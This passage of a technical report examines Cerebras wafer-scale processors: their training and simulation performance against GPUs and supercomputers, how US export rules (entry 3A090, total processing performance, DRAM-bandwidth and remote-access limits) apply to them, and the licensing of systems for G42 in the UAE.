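| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 12 | 92,000 | 102% of baseline |
| Jais 2 70B | Up to 64 | 123,000–246,000 | Close to 64 times one system's speed |

These figures show that efficiency stayed about the same as the models and clusters grew, but they don't show how high it was at the start. For example, if the smallest model used 30% of a wafer's peak speed, the largest Cerebras-GPT model used about 31%.

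In separate tests, 16 systems were 14.5 to 15.9 times as fast as one when the batch grew with the cluster. When the batch stayed fixed, going from four systems to eight halved each wafer's share of it and cut efficiency from 99% to 89% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Each wafer still had 135,000 tokens, so the weight transfer alone probably doesn't explain the loss.

Cerebras then built the Condor Galaxy clusters with G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. The first two have 64 CS-2s each. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) describes training the first Jais model on 16 of Condor Galaxy 1's systems. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a study of how to order training data, used Condor Galaxy 2 and reported that speed rose linearly up to 64 systems.

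*Beyond Random Sampling* rates that cluster at 4 exaflops of "AI compute", or 62.5 petaflops per system. *Cerebras-GPT* gives 7.5 dense petaflops per system, which would put the cluster at 0.48 exaflops, about the same as 480 H100 GPUs.

The Jais 2 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, were trained on up to 64 CS-2s from the first two clusters. This is evidence that weight streaming works for a complete, fairly large training run. But the final stage, which used a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, ran on Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to each prompt and is trained to favor the better ones. Weight streaming is slow at generating answers because each new token requires another pass through all the weights. At 0.93 seconds per pass, a 70-billion-parameter model would generate about one token per second for each answer. Wafers that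 hold the weights in SRAM could generate tokens much faster, but the operator would have to reload the weights whenever training changed them.

### Why a leading laboratory might choose GPUs

None of these runs came from a leading AI laboratory, and the largest model is about a fortieth the size of Kimi K3. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is for inference. Laboratories disclose little about their training hardware, and some may have tested wafers privately. But there are good technical reasons to train the largest models on GPUs.

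Batch size is probably the most important limit. With pure data parallelism, every extra wafer needs its own 104,000 tokens per batch, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch hardly improves each update. The developers of Jais 2 raised the larger model's batch from 7.9 million to 15.7 million tokens after measuring how much the gradients varied between examples. A batch of 15.7 million tokens could keep only about 150 WSE-3 wafers busy at full speed, with a combined peak performance about equal to that of 2,400 H100s. The largest cluster Cerebras offers, with 2,048 CS-3s, would need a batch of 213 million tokens. Larger training runs usually tolerate larger batches, but it is not clear that they tolerate batches this large.

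Mixture-of-experts models make the problem much worse because MemoryX would have to send every weight, while each token uses only a small fraction of them. If a model the size of Kimi K3 uses 100 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, each wafer needs 28 times as many tokens to hide the transfer, or 2.9 million. Five or six wafers would use up the 15.7-million-token batch. Cerebras could give each wafer different experts instead, but tokens would have to travel between wafers over the same slow connections.

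Software is harder to judge. *Cerebras-GPT* found weight streaming much easier than dividing a model among GPUs, which is plausible for a standard model that Cerebras's compiler already supports. But laboratories also write their own low-level code for new designs. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* found that programmers had to route data by hand, with less mature tools than Nvidia's. The SIGOPS article also concludes that current AI software doesn't make full use of wafer-scale chips.

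### A comparison based on data sheets

A laboratory choosing hardware would also want to know how much energy each option uses. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* addresses this question using peak speeds and rated power from published specifications rather than experiments. Kundu, Kaur and colleagues at Insaito, a custom-research company, also estimated the price of a CS-3 at $2.5 million.

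They report that a rack of two CS-3s has 7 times the 16-bit speed per watt of a rack of H100s and 2.15 times that of a rack of B200s. These ratios mix sparse and dense speeds. The 125 petaflops used for each CS-3 is a sparse speed, the H100 figure matches its dense speed, and the B200 figure appears to be sparse. The table shows the comparison recalculated with dense speeds, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate for the CS-3 and Nvidia's usual two-to-one ratio of sparse to dense speed for the B200.

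| Rack | Power | Listed speed | Listed petaflops per kW | Dense speed | Dense petaflops per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 CS-3s | 46 kW | 250 petaflops | 5.4 | 31 petaflops | 0.68 |
| 32 H100s | 41.6 kW | 32 petaflops | 0.77 | 32 petaflops | 0.77 |
| 24 B200s | 42.9 kW | 108 petaflops | 2.5 | 54 petaflops | 1.3 |

The correction reverses the result, making the H100 rack slightly more efficient than the wafers and the B200 rack nearly twice as efficient as the wafers. Wafers could still use less energy for a particular job if they came closer to their peak speed, but the comparison doesn't include data on that.

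The power figures also favour the CS-3. The comparison includes up to 1,200 terabytes of MemoryX storage for the CS-3, but the 46 kilowatts cover only the two CS-3s themselves. The Nvidia figures cover complete servers, including memory and main processors. Neither total includes the data centre's cooling plant.

Kundu and colleagues also calculate that one CS-3 has room to train a model with 10 trillion parameters, while the same model would need 417 B200s. They acknowledge that this calculation ignores training time. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, one CS-3 running at its full dense speed would take about 24,000 years to train the model.

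### Simulating fluids and heat

Physical simulations avoid many of these difficulties. A simulation that fits on the wafer can run for millions of steps without loading anything new, and each core communicates mostly with its neighbours. The rule that updates each grid point from those around it is called a stencil.

In 2020, engineers from Cerebras and the US National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) tested a CS-1, which housed the first-generation wafer, on equations like those in fluid simulations. *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* describes a grid of 600 by 595 by 1,536 points, with each 1,536-point column on its own core. In every iteration, each core exchanged its column with its four neighbours twice and contributed to four sums over the whole wafer. Each sum took less than 1.5 microseconds, so all four took at most about a fifth of the 28.1-microsecond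 iteration.

The wafer reached 0.86 petaflops, about a third of its peak. On a benchmark with similar demands, the 20 fastest supercomputers reached 0.5 to 3.1% of theirs. NETL's supercomputer, Joule, took about 6 milliseconds per iteration with 16,384 processor cores, 214 times as long as the wafer. Adding cores might not have helped much, since on a smaller grid Joule stopped getting faster beyond about 8,000 cores.

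The two machines solved slightly different problems. The wafer's grid had 2.5 times as many points, which makes its result more impressive, but Joule used 64-bit arithmetic and the wafer mostly used 16-bit. In a separate accuracy test, the error with the wafer's mostly 16-bit arithmetic stopped shrinking after seven iterations, at about 1%, while the error with 32-bit arithmetic kept shrinking. The engineers had not yet tested whether a 1% error was small enough for NETL's fluid-simulation program.

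Later studies used 32-bit arithmetic. *Massively scalable stencil algorithm* (2022) ran a 25-point stencil on the WSE-2. According to *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, this work was for modelling seismic waves, and the wafer's arithmetic speed limited performance, rather than its memory.

*Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* itself, by Belli and De Sensi, reports the largest advantage of the stencil studies. In a simulation of spreading heat, a WSE-3 was up to 342 times as fast as an A100 GPU. Several details make this less decisive than it sounds:

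- Most of the wafer results come from a simulator. Belli and De Sensi checked one stencil on a real CS-3, using up to 262,144 cores, and the results agreed to within about 5%.
- An A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so the wafer has 56 times as much silicon. Per square millimetre, it was about 6 times as fast as this 2020 GPU.
- The GPU program wasted half of its matrix arithmetic on zeros. Belli and De Sensi calculate that the wafer would still be 40 times as fast if a better program ran 8 times faster.
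- The times leave out loading the data. A grid of 32,768 by 32,768 points takes 29 milliseconds to enter the wafer at 150 gigabytes per second. At peak speed, the 1,000 iterations in the test would take only about 21.

The GPU was faster on grids smaller than 2,048 by 2,048, which left most of the wafer's cores unused. The wafer is therefore most useful for computations that use large grids and run for many iterations.

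### Simulating atoms

Molecular dynamics calculates the forces on every atom in a material, moves the atoms slightly and repeats. Each step covers about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), so a simulation of one millisecond takes a trillion steps. A supercomputer can handle more atoms by using more processors, but it can't speed up the steps in the same way, because the processors have to exchange data after every step.

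Researchers from Cerebras and three US national laboratories (Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore) assigned one simulated atom to each core of a WSE-2. In *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System* (2024), they simulated 801,792 tantalum atoms at 274,016 steps per second. This was 179 times as fast as Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and 55 times as fast as a cluster of ordinary processors.

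The team later sped up the program to more than 699,000 steps per second, or 457 times Frontier's speed, according to LLNL. Perez, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the mold*, then reached 1.144 million steps per second by using four cores per atom. Cerebras (2024) advertised this as 748 times Frontier's speed.

All three ratios imply the same Frontier speed, about 1,530 steps per second. The first two wafer runs had about 800,000 atoms, but the fastest had only 200,000, so the figure of 748 seems to compare simulations of different sizes. Perez and colleagues found that Frontier's speed levelled off below 0.3 microseconds of simulated time per day, or about 3,500 steps per second, even for small simulations on a single GPU die. The wafer is therefore at least 330 times as fast as Frontier at its best.

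Different number formats probably explain little of this gap. The wafer used 32-bit arithmetic and Frontier used 64-bit. The 64-bit numbers take twice as much memory bandwidth, but Frontier's GPUs have the same peak speed for both formats.

The wafer did so well because the forces in this model of a metal reach only a few atoms away. The program assigns atoms to cores according to their position in the material, so each core needs data only from a small area around it. As atoms move, cores occasionally swap them to keep neighbours close. The simulation runs more slowly when the forces reach farther. Each tungsten atom in the model interacts with 59 others, compared with 14 for tantalum, and the tungsten simulation ran at 314,000 steps per second with one core per atom, less than half the speed of the tantalum simulation.

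The test material also suited the wafer because it was a perfect crystal in a slab only six repeating units thick, which fits well on a flat grid of cores. In a thick block with the same number of atoms, more atoms would share each position on the grid, and cores would have to exchange data over a wider area.

A closer competitor is Anton 3, a machine built specifically to simulate biological molecules, which reached 980,000 steps per second with 24,000 atoms. The wafer was 17% faster with eight times as many atoms, but the force calculations are too different for a precise comparison. The wafer's clearer advantage is that researchers can program it for other kinds of forces.

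Frontier remains far better for very large simulations. Perez and colleagues estimate that the whole machine could process 25 trillion atom-steps per second (atoms multiplied by steps), about 45 times the wafer's 560 billion. They expect a cluster of wafers to handle larger materials at nearly the same speed per step. That will take careful programming, because a step lasts only 0.9 to 1.4 microseconds and a message between wafers takes 2 microseconds even on the CS-4. Each wafer would probably also have to simulate some of its neighbour's atoms, so that they could exchange data every few steps instead of after each one.

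## How US export rules measure a wafer-sized chip

US export rules apply the same thresholds to a wafer-sized chip as to a single GPU, because both are integrated circuits, even though buyers usually compare a wafer with a rack of GPUs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets those thresholds. Its control list has a numbered entry for each kind of restricted product, and the entry for AI processors is 3A090.

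Every wafer Cerebras has made scores far above the entry's main threshold, so the entry almost certainly covers them. The rules are harder to apply to an assembly like Tesla's Dojo tile, which could count as one chip or as 25. Cerebras's wafers score zero on a memory-bandwidth test that BIS introduced in January 2026.

### Entry 3A090

The entry covers integrated circuits that contain at least one digital processing unit, and it sets no maximum size. The regulations define a monolithic integrated circuit as one formed in or on a single piece of semiconductor, which fits an uncut wafer. A multichip integrated circuit is two or more monolithic ones bonded to a common substrate. A neighbouring entry, 3A001, also refers to wafers, but only to ordinary ones not yet cut into chips, which exporters judge by the limits for those chips.

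BIS scores a circuit by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, so it counts as two operations, as on most data sheets. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. The exporter adds up the scores of all the processing units on the circuit.

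Tesla's D1 die, for example, has a dense speed of 362 teraflops, or 181 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 181 × 16, or about 5,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score at both lengths.

The exporter has to use the dense speed for chips that can skip zeros. If the exporter could use the WSE-3's advertised sparse speed of 125 petaflops, the chip would have a TPP of 2 million instead of 250,000.

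The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which foundries use at about 16 nanometres and below. It excludes memory dies and wiring-only carriers. A processor made entirely with older, flat transistors has no applicable area, so its density can't be calculated.

The entry has two paragraphs for processors, and a chip falls under a paragraph if it meets either of that paragraph's rows:

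| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. Exporters need a licence to send chips in either paragraph to China, although BIS has let them ship some chips in paragraph .b after giving notice. The licence requirement also covers shipments anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Holland & Knight, 2026).

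### How the entry has changed

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, probably wouldn't have covered Cerebras's wafers. It applied only to chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting memory. The WSE-2, Cerebras's product at the time, had a TPP of about 120,000, 25 times the threshold of 4,800. But it kept nearly all its traffic on the wafer, and its system had only twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet connections, which carry 300 gigabytes per second counting both directions.

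A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that version with the current paragraphs .a and .b. The new thresholds don't depend on links between chips.

BIS has amended the entry several times since then, mainly to add controls on memory and new duties for foundries. The latest change came on November 19, 2026. *Morrison Foerster's BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access (2026)* lists no change to the thresholds among the rule's main changes. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries for which exporters need a licence. It also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, which include China and the United Arab Emirates, home of Cerebras's customer G42.

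### What the wafers score

The table applies both measures to the processors described so far, and to one printed field of a WSE-3 as if Cerebras sold it as a separate chip. The scores are calculations from published or estimated speeds, not official classifications.

| Processor | Dense 16-bit speed | Area (mm²) | TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 teraflops | 814 | 15,800 | 19.4 | .a |
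| Tesla D1 die | 362 teraflops | 645 | 5,800 | 9.0 | .a |
| Dojo tile, as one chip | 9.05 petaflops | 16,125 | 145,000 | 9.0 | .a |
| One WSE-3 field | 186 teraflops | 550 | 3,000 | 5.4 | .b |
| WSE-3 | 15.6 petaflops | 46,225 | 250,000 | 5.4 | .a |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 25–31 petaflops | 46,225 | 400,000–500,000 | 8.7–10.8 | .a |

The WSE-3's TPP is 52 times the threshold of 4,800. A wafer that stayed under the threshold would have a dense 16-bit speed below 300 teraflops, less than a third of an H100's, and would be of little use for AI.

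The Cerebras wafer's performance density is only about a quarter of the H100's. Its SRAM takes up area without doing any arithmetic, and Xie and colleagues also attribute the low speed per unit of area to Cerebras's small cores.

The WSE-3 may not be below the 5.92 threshold, because its dense speed of 15.6 petaflops is an estimate and 17.1 petaflops would be enough to reach it. The Turbo is above the threshold even at The Next Web's figure of 25 petaflops, the lower of the two estimates of its speed. Cerebras therefore appears to have pushed the same silicon over the threshold by raising the clock speed.

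This makes almost no legal difference for a whole wafer, because TPP alone puts the WSE-3 in paragraph .a. The WSE-3 also fits the last row of the thresholds, which has no upper limit on TPP, but an exporter could hardly use that row to avoid paragraph .a, which is stricter.

If Cerebras sold the fields separately, the clock speed would determine which paragraph covers them. At the WSE-3's speed, one field would fall under paragraph .b. At the Turbo's speed, it would have a TPP of 4,800 to 6,000 and a density well above 5.92, which would put it in paragraph .a. A field from the older WSE-2 would have a TPP of only about 1,400 and fall outside the entry, even though the complete wafer has a TPP of 120,000.

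This happens because TPP grows with the amount of silicon in a chip and density doesn't. BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with large numbers of small, fast chips. A wafer instead puts a lot of fairly slow silicon in one piece, so it easily exceeds the TPP limit.

Neither measure includes memory or links. By TPP, a WSE-3 equals about 16 H100s. That is a fair guide to peak arithmetic, but it is little help in judging which would be more useful for a particular job.

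### The DRAM-bandwidth test

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced a test that includes memory bandwidth. Officials had previously reviewed licence applications for China and Macau under a presumption of denial. They now decide case by case if the chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify.

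Even if a chip meets both limits, the exporter has to certify, among other things, that American customers won't face delays and that exports of the chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of US shipments, measured by TPP. An independent US laboratory has to check the chip's specifications. The policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

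Total DRAM bandwidth covers the connection between a chip and its DRAM, whether the DRAM is in the same package or elsewhere. But the exporter leaves out the bandwidth of any link that already counts towards the chip's "interconnect bandwidth".

A WSE-3 has no DRAM of its own, and the bandwidth of its SRAM doesn't count toward the limit. Each system comes with a server that has 6 terabytes of DRAM for KV caches, but the wafer reaches it through its external connections, which count as interconnect, so the wafer's total DRAM bandwidth is zero. Even if BIS counted those connections as memory bandwidth, the total would be at most 300 gigabytes per second, less than a twentieth of the limit.

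The whole wafer still fails the test because its TPP is 12 times the limit, but a smaller chip of the same design could pass. A strip of seven printed fields, a twelfth of the WSE-3, would have a TPP of about 20,800, just under the limit of 21,000. Its DRAM bandwidth would be zero, although its 3.7 gigabytes of SRAM would have a bandwidth of 1.75 million gigabytes per second, about 270 times the limit for DRAM.

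Such a strip wouldn't qualify today, because Cerebras doesn't sell one. It would also be hard to use for large models, since storing 140 gigabytes of weights would take 38 strips. But the example shows that the DRAM limit is a good proxy for decode speed only in chips that keep their weights in DRAM. The application also has to give the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the amount of DRAM in its package and its peak power, but not the size or speed of its SRAM.

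Future wafers could far exceed the limit on DRAM bandwidth. If the 60 HBM stacks planned for TSMC's SoW-X each supplied one terabyte per second, the wafer would have about nine times the permitted bandwidth. Cerebras's planned CS-6 would have DRAM stacked on the wafer, and that DRAM would probably need bandwidth far above the limit to match the speed of today's SRAM.

### Separate dies on one carrier

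Paragraph .a covers the Dojo tile whether the tile is treated as one chip or as 25, because a single D1 die has a TPP of 5,800. The tile's 40 input and output dies could lower its density if they have non-planar transistors, but they would have to average more than 208 square millimetres each to bring it below 5.92. Even then, the tile's TPP would keep it in paragraph .a.

With smaller dies, whether the carrier counts as one integrated circuit or many could decide whether 3A090 applies at all. Suppose a die has an area of 150 square millimetres and a TPP of 1,500. Its density is 10, but density only matters for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so 3A090 does not cover the die on its own. A carrier with 25 of these dies has a combined TPP of 37,500, which is nearly eight times the 4,800 threshold if the carrier counts as one circuit, but 3A090 covers none of it if each die counts separately.

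The definitions favour counting the assembly as one circuit. Dies bonded to a wafer-sized carrier fit the definition of a multichip integrated circuit. The main alternative is an "electronic assembly", which the regulations define as a group of connected components that can be replaced as a unit and normally be taken apart. Dies that are bonded to a carrier and wired together can't normally be taken apart. The formula for performance density also supports counting the assembly as one circuit, because it adds up the area of all the logic dies, which implies that one circuit can contain several.

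The January 2026 rule makes this less certain. It excludes bandwidth to "other ICs on the same package" from interconnect bandwidth, which implies that one package can contain several integrated circuits. The phrase may refer only to HBM stacks, which are circuits too, but it could also include a second compute die.

Whether the dies on a carrier count as one circuit or as separate circuits could determine whether they exceed the January limits. A carrier might hold 20 dies like the H100's, each with 2,000 gigabytes per second of HBM bandwidth. Each die would be under both limits if counted separately. As one circuit, the carrier would have a TPP of about 316,000 and a DRAM bandwidth of 40,000 gigabytes per second, far above both limits.

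A manufacturer can ask BIS to formally classify a product before exporting it, which would settle how the rules apply to a finished assembly. The classification would not cover the case where a customer imports loose dies and joins them later, because the exporter would have only individual dies to score.

### Foundries and loose dies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close that gap in January 2025 with rules for foundries and packaging companies. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry or packaging company that exports a logic chip made on a process of about 16 nanometres or below must presume that the chip belongs in paragraph .a and is meant for data centres, unless it can show otherwise. BIS published a correction to the entry a month later.

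A company could overcome the presumption in three ways, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Two depended on the designer being "approved" or "authorized", and the third on an approved packaging company. If the designer had neither status, the packager had to confirm that the finished package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. This limit was to rise in later years for packages without HBM.

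The transistor count applies to the whole package, which makes it much harder to avoid the limit by splitting a large processor into small dies. If each of the 25 dies in the earlier example had 5 billion transistors, each die would be well under the limit, but the finished assembly would have 125 billion. A foundry that sent the dies to an approved packager would therefore learn how large the final product was. It could not ship loose dies to a designer in China just because each one scored below 1,600.

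Cerebras's wafer has 4 trillion transistors, 133 times the limit. But the presumption changes little for Cerebras, because the wafer's actual performance already puts it in paragraph .a. The rule matters more to a designer that wants to build something like a Dojo tile from dies that look harmless individually.

In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved a deadline in the note on the presumption from April 13 to December 31. In November, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption for chips designed in countries where advanced AI chips require a licence, so Chinese designers have fewer ways to have dies made at a foreign foundry.

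The US can apply these rules to a Taiwanese foundry through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept the provision's worldwide scope for advanced computing chips. But a presumption about exports does not stop a Chinese foundry from making dies for a Chinese customer, who could then join them on a carrier in China. To limit that, the US relies mainly on its separate controls on chipmaking equipment.

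### High-bandwidth memory

A manufacturer of large assemblies may also have to import HBM. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* added a third paragraph to 3A090 to cover HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of about 115 square millimetres that supplies one terabyte per second has roughly four times that bandwidth per square millimetre.

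Paragraph .c applies to HBM sold separately. If a manufacturer has packaged the HBM with a processor, and the product's main function is processing, the exporter scores the processor instead. A finished SoW-X wafer would therefore fall under paragraph .a, but its 60 HBM stacks would fall under paragraph .c if a supplier exported them separately.

An SRAM-only wafer needs no HBM, so the export control on HBM doesn't affect it. That could make wafer-scale designs more attractive in China, where companies have trouble buying HBM. But a designer with access only to older processes would get less SRAM on each wafer, as Cerebras did with its 16-nanometre WSE-1.

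### From chips to systems and data centres

Customers buy the wafer inside a computer, the CS-3. Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components with at least one chip that reaches the limits in 3A090. The wafer is controlled by itself, and the CS-3 is controlled because it contains one. Other entries on the control list, such as those for equipment with encryption, have separate ".z" paragraphs for products that contain these chips.

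Entry 4A090 doesn't add up the TPP of the chips in a computer. It therefore covers a machine with one WSE-3 but not one with a thousand chips that each have a TPP of 1,500, even though the second machine has six times the total TPP.

Licence applicants, however, had to add up the TPP of all the integrated circuits in each item under the rules in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade regulations. A CS-4 with three wafers would have a total of 1.2 to 1.5 million. The same paragraph of the rules mentions national TPP allocations, which were part of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS formally rescinded in November, so the requirement may have changed.

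Other countries' control lists can give a very different result. The lists of the European Union and the United Kingdom draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, which rates computers by "adjusted peak performance". This counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Cerebras's wafers compute with shorter numbers, so a system built from them would score zero no matter how many it had. Governments can also impose national controls, so an exporter may still need a licence to ship a wafer despite the zero score.

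The US rule of November 2026 uses total TPP in a new way, to limit remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities (2026)*. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster add that the total can include several data centres if they are linked and run as one. The rule also applies to US-origin chips built into a foreign product.

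The limit equals about 760 H100s or 48 WSE-3 wafers. It also equals 24 to 30 Turbo wafers, which would fill eight to ten CS-4 racks. An Nvidia GB300 GPU has a TPP of about 60,000, based on 15 dense petaflops at 4 bits, so the limit equals 200 of them.

Measured this way, the limit is much tighter for wafers than for GPUs for serving a very large model. Suppose the Chinese company Moonshot AI wanted to rent hardware abroad to run Kimi K3. The 59 wafers the model needs would have a TPP of about 15 million if they were WSE-3s and 24 to 30 million if they were Turbos, so the supplier would need a licence to give Moonshot even one full cluster to itself. The 16 GB300 GPUs on which the vLLM project ran the same model have a combined TPP of 960,000, so Moonshot could rent 12 such groups and stay under the limit.

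Most of the wafers' arithmetic capacity would go unused, but TPP includes all of it. A provider that shared one cluster among several customers might be able to count only Moonshot's portion, depending on how BIS measures access to shared hardware. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold and the method of adding up TPP as key issues for companies to raise in comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

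## Licensing Cerebras systems for the United Arab Emirates

Cerebras's business in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has been the main test of export licensing for wafer-scale systems. Two related customers there, G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), provided 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025. G42 wanted to own part of Cerebras as well as buy its systems, so one US review covered the investment and another, by BIS, covered the exports.

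### Condor Galaxy stayed in the United States

G42 was founded in 2018 and is backed by the UAE government. Its partnership with Cerebras began in July 2023 and gave Cerebras the money to produce its systems in volume, according to The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer*. The two companies planned to build the Condor Galaxy clusters in four phases. In April 2024, G42 agreed to buy $300 million of hardware, software and services for the clusters.

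Three months after the partnership began, BIS extended its licence requirement for AI chips to a group of countries that included the UAE. Cerebras then obtained a licence to send CS-2 systems to G42 there, but didn't need it for the orders it already had. In August 2024 Cerebras submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public. According to the draft, every system G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or due to go there. G42 accounted for 83% of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024, a total of about $184 million.

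An earlier draft, from June 2024, describes the Condor Galaxy Cloud as owned by G42 and used by Cerebras to sell computing to other customers. A company in Abu Dhabi could therefore own a large cluster of wafers without an export licence, because the requirement depended on where the machines were, not who owned them.

### The review of G42's investment

G42 also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras stock by April 2025, which would have given it more than 5% of the company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, can block such a purchase or attach conditions if it threatens national security. Cerebras and G42 notified the committee voluntarily. They later changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares and argued that it no longer needed a review, according to *Cerebras likely to delay plans of going public* (Edwards, 2024). The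 review continued anyway, and Cerebras did not go public in October 2024 as planned.

On March 31, 2025, Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). NBC Miami reported that Cerebras had obtained clearance to sell the shares, but EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* reported that the switch to non-voting shares had made clearance unnecessary. The difference matters because the committee can attach security conditions to a deal it approves, but not to one outside its authority.

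Making G42's shares non-voting also removed only a small part of its influence over Cerebras. A 5% shareholder has little power over a company's decisions even with votes, and most of G42's influence came from providing 87% of Cerebras's revenue. CFIUS reviews ownership and had no general power over how much G42 bought.

In October 2025, Cerebras withdrew its first application to go public, days after it raised $1.1 billion from private investors, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025). It filed again in 2026 and now trades on Nasdaq.

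### What the licences covered

By May 2026, Cerebras had obtained licences to export the CS-2, the CS-3 and the "future CS-4" to both G42 and MBZUAI, according to its amended registration statement (Cerebras, 2026). BIS had therefore licensed the CS-4 at least three months before Cerebras introduced it publicly.

The licences require both Cerebras and its customer to take "rigorous security and compliance" measures against abuse and diversion, which means passing a system on to someone the licence doesn't cover. Cerebras expected to spend more on staff, technology and procedures to meet these conditions. If either side breaks them, BIS can revoke the licence, even after Cerebras has built the systems, and the government can impose fines or criminal penalties. Cerebras warned investors that it could not guarantee that its compliance procedures worked or that its customers had followed the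 rules.

Cerebras has some ability to notice if a customer diverts its systems, because it manages some of the clusters it has sold and says the hardware is difficult to repair in the field. A customer that secretly moved a system would risk losing Cerebras's support. But Cerebras sometimes supplies spare systems for use during repairs, and anyone checking for diversion would have to track those too.

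The agreements and rules that apply to Cerebras's systems use several different units:

| Arrangement | Unit |
|---|---|
| G42's 2024 purchase agreement | Dollars |
| Condor Galaxy clusters | Systems and exaflops |
| UAE export licences, as Cerebras describes them | System models and named customers |
| OpenAI's contract | Megawatts |
| November 2026 limit on remote access | TPP |

A limit on the number of systems caps computing power only while each system's performance stays the same. A customer with permission to import 100 systems would get roughly five or six times as much computing power from CS-4s as from CS-3s. BIS could avoid this by setting the limit in total processing performance (TPP).

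Dollar figures are an even less reliable guide. Cerebras's 2025 hardware revenue, from all customers, was $358 million, which would pay for about 140 CS-3 systems at the price of $2.5 million each that Kundu and colleagues estimated. But Cerebras spent $205 million producing that hardware, which would cover about 450 systems at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $450,000 in parts for a CS-3 and its memory server. The two estimates are equivalent to about 2,300 and 7,200 H100s in computing power.

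### Shipping a system or renting one

A customer in Abu Dhabi can use a wafer in California over the internet. This isn't an export, so Cerebras doesn't need a licence. The customer gets much the same computing as it would from its own system, but the US government has far more control.

If officials decide that a customer is misusing a system located in the United States, a court can order the operator to cut off access, and investigators can inspect the machine. Once a system is in Abu Dhabi, BIS can revoke the licence and stop further shipments, but it can't switch the system off or bring it back. In May 2026 Cerebras warned that the war in the Middle East exposed infrastructure there to greater risk.

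Keeping the hardware at home gives much less control over what a customer makes with it. A trained model is a file that the customer can download. The weights of the larger Jais 2 model, for example, would take about two minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. This hardly matters when a model's developers publish the weights, but if the model is secret or dangerous, the location of the wafers would offer little protection after training.

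Remote access also makes it harder to know who the user is. An export licence names the recipient, but a cloud provider may have thousands of customers, some of whom may resell their access. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trains a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Cerebras told investors in 2026 that it was still watching this proposal and a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act. It had written in 2024 that its cloud service had controls to keep out users in embargoed countries.

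The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to users based in China or another embargoed country, so it wouldn't stop Cerebras from renting wafers to G42. It matters more if G42 rents out the systems it imports. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could rent a cluster of 64 CS-2s to a Chinese company, because the cluster's TPP of about 7.7 million is under the rule's limit of 12 million. A cluster of 64 CS-3s would exceed the limit, at 16 million. A licence for the systems could forbid such rentals whatever the size of the cluster.

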